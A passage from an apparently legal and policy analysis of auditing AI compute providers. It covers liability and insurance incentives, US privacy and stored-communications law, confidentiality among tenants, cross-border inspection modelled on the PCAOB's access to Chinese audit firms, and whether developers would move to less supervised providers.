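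An insurer could require an audit before it covered a provider. A discount on the premium wouldn't be enough alone, since the audit cuts the provider's expected liability by only $0.5 million and an insurer would have little reason to offer a larger discount than that. A refusal to insure would be more persuasive if the provider's lenders or customers insisted on cover. Some insurers are already moving towards excluding harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, and they expect insurance to work better for the risks of running AI systems than for the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models. Insurers understand risks like a break-in at a data centre, but not the damage from stolen weights.

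A government that buys AI services could require the supplier's compute providers to accept audits and carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. For the provider in the example, the audit would be worthwhile if the contract brought in more than $1.5 million a year in profit. That is a small sum for a large cloud company, so procurement looks like the easiest way to start.

| Method | What it would take in the example | Main weakness |
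|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | An expected penalty of $1.5 million a year | Needs a new law and somebody to enforce it |
| Larger share of liability | 40% of the harm instead of 10% | Victims still have to prove their case |
| Safe harbour | A share of at least 20%, and full protection | Worth little to a provider that has little liability |
| Insurance conditions | A refusal to cover unaudited providers, and a need for cover | Insurers may exclude the risk instead |
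| Procurement rules | $1.5 million a year in profit from the contract | Reaches only the sites that serve the government |

### The reward for not looking

An audit might weaken the provider's legal position if something goes wrong, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Liability for aiding and abetting depends on what the provider knew, and so does the EU's protection for hosts. An audit report that says an administrator could copy the weights is useful to the provider, but a victim's lawyer would also seek it as evidence that the provider knew of the risk.

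In the Character Technologies case, the judge inferred that Google knew about a defect from concerns it had in 2021, before there was any evidence about whether Google had since dealt with them. In the Arizona trial, the passenger's lawyers showed that Uber's own software had rated her ride 0.81 out of 1 for the risk of a serious incident, but the jury still didn't find Uber negligent. Evidence of knowledge doesn't always decide a case, but a company's lawyers would understandably prefer not to have such evidence on record.

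Suppose the audit in this example halves the chance of theft but also produces a report that makes a court more likely to blame the provider. If the report raised the provider's share from 10% to 20%, its expected cost would still be $1 million a year, and it would have spent $2 million on the audit without lowering that cost. If the share rose above 20%, even a free audit would leave the provider worse off.

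A duty to keep records or make inquiries could remove this reward for ignorance. If the law required the provider to know who could reach the weights, it couldn't defend itself by saying that it never checked. A court could treat a missing log as evidence against it, much as the EU Directive treats a refusal to disclose. If the provider's share were 20% whether or not it had checked, an audit would again cut its expected cost from $2 million to $1 million. That saving still wouldn't cover the price of the audit, so the duty would have to be combined with one of the other methods.

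The duty would also need its own penalty. *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)* (2023), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the Supreme Court as accepting that inaction can be culpable where there is an independent duty to act. But the Court added in *Taamneh* that such a duty wouldn't have made the platforms' distant inaction aiding and abetting. A compute provider that broke a record-keeping law would probably be liable for breaking that law but not for the attack.

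In Europe the duty would have to be specific, because the Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. A requirement to log who enters a server hall shouldn't conflict with that. Under the Act, a host also doesn't lose its liability protection just because it investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A law on AI audits could copy this idea by counting a finding against a provider only if it failed to fix the problem within, say, 60 days, which would give providers a reason to read the report.

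## What limits do privacy, secrecy and borders set?

Even if a law required Amazon to log everyone who could access Claude's weights, an auditor might not be able to read the log. Privacy law restricts what Amazon may disclose about its customers, other customers in the same data center have their own secrets, and the data center may be in a country whose government keeps foreign inspectors out.

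### When monitoring becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by private companies acting for their own reasons. It therefore doesn't normally apply to an auditor hired by Anthropic, or to Amazon when it checks that customers follow its rules. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that when a company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent and the Amendment applies.

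Courts have mostly drawn the line between private and government searches in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images that they find, but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google hadn't become a government agent by scanning customers' files, because no law required it to scan them. By the same reasoning, the government could probably require Amazon to report a large training run that Amazon already knew about. A law that made Amazon search for such runs would be legally riskier, especially if Amazon had to look inside encrypted data that it has no business reason to read.

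If Amazon's monitoring software flagged a job as undeclared training and no employee looked into it, officials might need a warrant to open the underlying files. Appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. Two ruled against opening files without a warrant, because officials would learn more than the company had, and two allowed it.

Officials may not need a warrant for some records. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials. Lu expects courts to apply it to usage logs and records of how much computing a customer bought, but to protect encrypted files.

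The Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine since Lu wrote. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had obtained Google's records of which phones had been near a robbed credit union. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the phones' owners had let Google collect the data. It contrasted location records, which showed a phone's position about every two minutes, with phone numbers and bank records. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the doctrine now depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it.

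On that reading, Lu's conclusion about usage data probably still holds. A bill for 100,000 chips reveals little about anyone's private life, and Amazon needs to know the hours of use to calculate it. Training data and weights are more like the emails and documents that, according to the Court, people reasonably see as their own even when stored on Google's servers.

The legal status of detailed power readings is less clear. Providers collect them to keep their machines running, but good software could infer from them what a customer was doing. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. That decision depended mainly on the special protection of the home, so it may not help the owner of a data centre. Still, the argument that a power reading is just a billing record gets weaker as the reading reveals more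 about a computing job.

The developer's consent solves most of these problems if it is specific. Courts disagree about whether customers consent to a search by accepting ordinary terms of service. One held that Microsoft's terms let the company scan a customer's private folders, while another held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though their internet provider had reserved a right of access. An audit clause should therefore list the records the auditor may see and state whether the auditor may pass them to officials. But a developer hiding a training run has no reason to sign such a clause.

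Compute providers could also object on their own behalf, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Lu thinks a duty to report facts, such as how much computing a training run used, would probably survive a challenge. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks would be harder to defend because it requires an opinion. Lu also argues that the government probably can't make a provider write software to get around its own encryption. Apple raised this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

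A law that required disclosure of only chip-hours and similar facts would avoid most of these challenges. Lu concedes that regulators would then learn less about what a model can do.

### What a provider may hand over

The Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal statute, treats the contents of communications differently from other records about a customer (*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2702*). A company that offers computing to the public generally may not disclose contents to anyone without consent, but it may give other records to "any person other than a governmental entity".

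Under the Act, Amazon doesn't need Anthropic's consent to tell a private auditor how many chip-hours Anthropic used, but it normally can't tell a regulator unless Anthropic consents or the regulator uses legal process. Contracts tend to be stricter about private auditors than about regulators. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, bars CoreWeave from volunteering confidential information to an auditor but allows disclosure when the law compels it.

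The table applies the Act to the records an auditor might want. Where chip-hours and weights belong is an interpretation, not settled law.

| Record | Private auditor | US regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and session times | The provider may disclose them if its contract allows | An administrative subpoena is enough |
| Chip-hours and power use | The provider may disclose them if its contract allows | Needs the customer's consent, a court order or a warrant |
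| Prompts, replies, training data and possibly weights | Needs consent | Needs consent or, usually, a warrant |
| Entry logs covering the provider's own staff | The Act probably doesn't apply, so the provider decides | The Act probably doesn't apply, but the regulator needs power from another law |

Model weights are a difficult case because the Act covers material created by processing what a customer sent. If Anthropic uploads training data to Amazon and trains a model there, the weights arguably fit that description.

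Prompts and replies matter most after an incident. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both count as contents under the Act, and that the Act covers AI companies as well as their hosts. The government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records. Pfefferkorn admits, however, that the agent may have just reused an old template. If Pfefferkorn is right, Anthropic might need its users' consent, or another exception in the Act, before showing their conversations to an auditor. METR presumably avoided this problem at OpenAI because the transcripts it read came from a test.

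Some compute providers may fall outside the Act. SpaceX negotiates leases with a few large tenants, so it may not offer computing "to the public". Pell, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has proposed updating the Act's definition of processing services to fit modern systems.

A regulator also has to give a company a chance to object. Los Angeles used to let police read hotels' guest registers on demand. According to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this down 5–4 because hotels couldn't ask for a review before complying. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an administrative subpoena would have given them that chance. An officer who reasonably suspects that a hotel will tamper with its register can seize the register while the challenge is pending.

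The rule is looser for closely regulated industries, but Little thinks the Court narrowed that exception, as discussed in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*. AI data centres might not qualify for it. The unannounced inspections that AAL-4 requires may therefore be easier to arrange by contract than by statute. An agency could at least order a provider to preserve its logs while a judge considered the objection.

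A private auditor whose contract gives it enough access doesn't need a warrant or subpoena, but it can't seize anything. The difference between auditors and regulators could shrink as states make audits compulsory. If Illinois told an auditor which of Amazon's records to search and wanted the results for a prosecution, a court might treat the auditor as the state's agent.

### Rivals and governments in the same building

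Cloud companies keep even basic figures secret, such as how many GPUs they have at each location. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts in 2023 and 2024, including three from large cloud companies, and none would or could provide these figures. Auditors need them for compute accounting, but competitors would want them too.

One answer is on-site review, in which the auditor reads the records on the provider's computer at the provider's office and takes away only agreed notes, much as the Federal Reserve's examiners did at Amazon in 2019. This makes leaks less likely, but the provider can see which records interest the auditor, and the auditor can't check a detail later without going back. The auditor could also take away a hash of each log, the short fingerprint described earlier, to check on the next visit that nobody has changed the log,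 though a hash can't show that the log was accurate in the first place.

Another answer is to restrict who is on the audit team. The provider and its tenants could approve a short list of people who promise not to work for a competitor for a year. One team would count the chips in the whole building, and separate teams would look at each tenant's records. But few people know how to audit frontier AI, and a company with a veto could use it to exclude the toughest auditors. The contract should allow a veto only for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a failed background check.

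Government customers are the hardest to accommodate. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the provider says that 15,000 of them do classified work for a government. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, those 15,000 could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than four times the EU threshold. An auditor who can't examine them can't rule out that the developer used some of them. Someone with a security clearance could confirm that the developer has no access to those chips without revealing what they do. Everyone else would have to trust that person, and another country's government might refuse to.

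Auditors can also publish only a summary, but even that may reveal confidential information. Suppose outsiders know that a building holds 200,000 chips and has two tenants. If an auditor reports that one tenant rents 120,000 of them, outsiders can work out that the other has at most 80,000. A statement that the auditor found no undeclared run above 10^25 operations would reveal much less. Readers couldn't check the auditor's arithmetic, though, so a second auditor should be able to repeat some of it from the original records.

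An audit can also make it easier to steal a model's weights. The auditor's laptop might hold files showing where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences failed, which gives one more person access to this information. Auditors can reduce the risk by not handling the weights. To test an access rule, for example, they can watch an employee try to break it. They can also withhold the details of a weakness from publication until the provider fixes it or a deadline passes, so that the provider can't delay publication by delaying the repair.

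Taking fewer records helps too, but it makes the auditor more likely to miss something. If an auditor copied the entry logs for 25 random days instead of the whole year, a thief who stole the copies would learn much less. But if an intruder had entered the building on only one day that year, there would be just a 7% chance that the sample included that day.

### Two countries, two sets of rules

Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered GPUs in October 2023. They found 101 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, in 30 countries, including 27 in China and 22 in the US. Only the US and the Netherlands had regions with Nvidia's H100, then its most powerful chip for training. These figures are three years old and leave out private clusters and Google's own TPUs, but they show that a developer could easily use computing power in several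 legal jurisdictions at once.

A government can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory. If it tries to reach machines abroad, the other country may object. Under the Stored Communications Act, an American cloud company can obey a foreign government's order for the contents of communications only if that government has a suitable agreement with the US. If the European Commission wanted conversations stored on Amazon's machines, it would probably do better to ask the developer, because the AI Act already lets it question the developer.

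An entry log at a European data centre names people, so the EU's data-protection law restricts sending it to an auditor in the US. The auditor could read it in Europe instead, or the provider could replace the names with codes. Each person would need the same code at every site, or the auditor might not notice that one technician had visited three buildings shortly before a theft.

The location of the chips may not determine which country's law applies to the records. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* distinguishes three kinds of cloud: one that splits data between countries, one that keeps it in a single country, and one that puts a separate trustee in charge of access. It finds the same American legal power can produce very different results depending on the type. An auditor should therefore ask where the provider keeps its logs and who can open them, as well as where the chips are.

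Developers can often solve a privacy problem by giving consent, but no company can waive a government's secrecy laws.

### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit firms

The best precedent comes from accounting. The PCAOB, the American regulator of listed companies' auditors, inspects those auditors' work even when they are abroad. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect audits of Chinese companies with shares listed in the US, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). As a result, no American official could fully check the work of Alibaba's auditor, for example. The Chinese authorities cited state-secrets laws, among other reasons (DLA Piper, 2022).

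Congress eventually made access a condition of using American stock markets:

1. In December 2020 the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to identify companies whose auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect. These companies then had three years before they faced removal from American exchanges.
2. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it couldn't fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.
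3. On August 26, 2022, Chinese authorities signed an agreement that promised the PCAOB access to audit papers and staff at any firm it chose.
4. From September, 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing that promise.
5. On December 15, the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. It withdrew its earlier determination, and the three-year clock started again.

By December 13, the SEC's list had reached 173 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an obvious interest in calling the outcome a success, but the visit doesn't seem to have been just for show. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese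 Auditing Firms* reports that the inspectors examined audits of state-owned companies and found numerous deficiencies.

The threat worked because the companies it targeted wanted American investors' money, which gave China's government a reason to compromise. A country or bloc with a large market could take the same approach with AI. The EU, for example, could impose a sales ban like the FDA's on models trained in data centres that auditors couldn't check, wherever the data centres were. The ban would put no pressure on a developer that didn't sell its models abroad, such as one working only for its own country's military.

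A data centre is also harder to inspect than an audit firm. Audit papers and staff can travel to Hong Kong, and a provider's bills and logs could too. But an inspector has to enter the building to count the chips or test the doors, and a government may see that as a much bigger intrusion.

It might help to copy the PCAOB's arrangement, in which its inspectors checked the Chinese auditors' work and didn't have to audit Alibaba themselves. A local auditor could inspect a data centre, and a foreign regulator could review that auditor's files and question the staff. The regulator would still depend on what the local auditor had seen, but it would have a better chance of spotting careless work than it would from a final report alone.

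The agreement was between governments, so a private auditor couldn't have negotiated it. It also came 20 months after the law, and a developer could train several models in that time. Countries would need to agree on access before a developer moved its weights to a site, because the developer might leave the site before they finished negotiating.

### Would developers move to less supervised providers?

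A common objection to audit rules is that customers will avoid them by switching providers. If Amazon must admit auditors and a foreign cloud company doesn't have to, a developer with something to hide will choose the foreign one. Supervised providers would then lose business, and auditors would learn less than before.

There is little direct evidence for or against this. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that any advanced chips reaching China despite American export controls were probably in private clusters, because public cloud companies would be more reluctant to use them openly and risk losing their business with Nvidia. This fits the objection, but it is one person's guess about smuggled chips and doesn't show how customers respond to audits.

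A compute provider that received many requests from auditors might also avoid scrutiny by no longer keeping the records they wanted. Google made a similar change to its location data. Pfefferkorn recounts that after Google began complying with police demands to identify phones near a crime scene, these demands grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US. Google later changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer answer them. If a compute provider stopped keeping records, that would be harder to detect than a move abroad, which is a good reason for laws and contracts to specify how long providers must keep logs.

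The cost of an audit alone probably wouldn't make a large developer move. The $2 million audit in the earlier example would cost less than 0.2% of one month's rent at SpaceX's original price of $1.25 billion. It might matter more to a customer paying $5 million a month, for whom it would be about 3% of a year's rent. Long contracts also keep large developers from leaving quickly. But a developer can send new work elsewhere without breaking existing contracts, and one that wants to keep a training run secret may be willing to pay a lot.

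Lawmakers can make moving less attractive by attaching the duty to the developer or its model. If Anthropic had to provide the same evidence from every host before it could sell a model, it would gain no advantage by moving to a less supervised provider. The rule would have to add up the developer's computing across all its hosts, as in the earlier example with four providers.

Under such a rule, developers could legally avoid having their records compared with an outside company's only by building their own data centres, as Meta mostly does.
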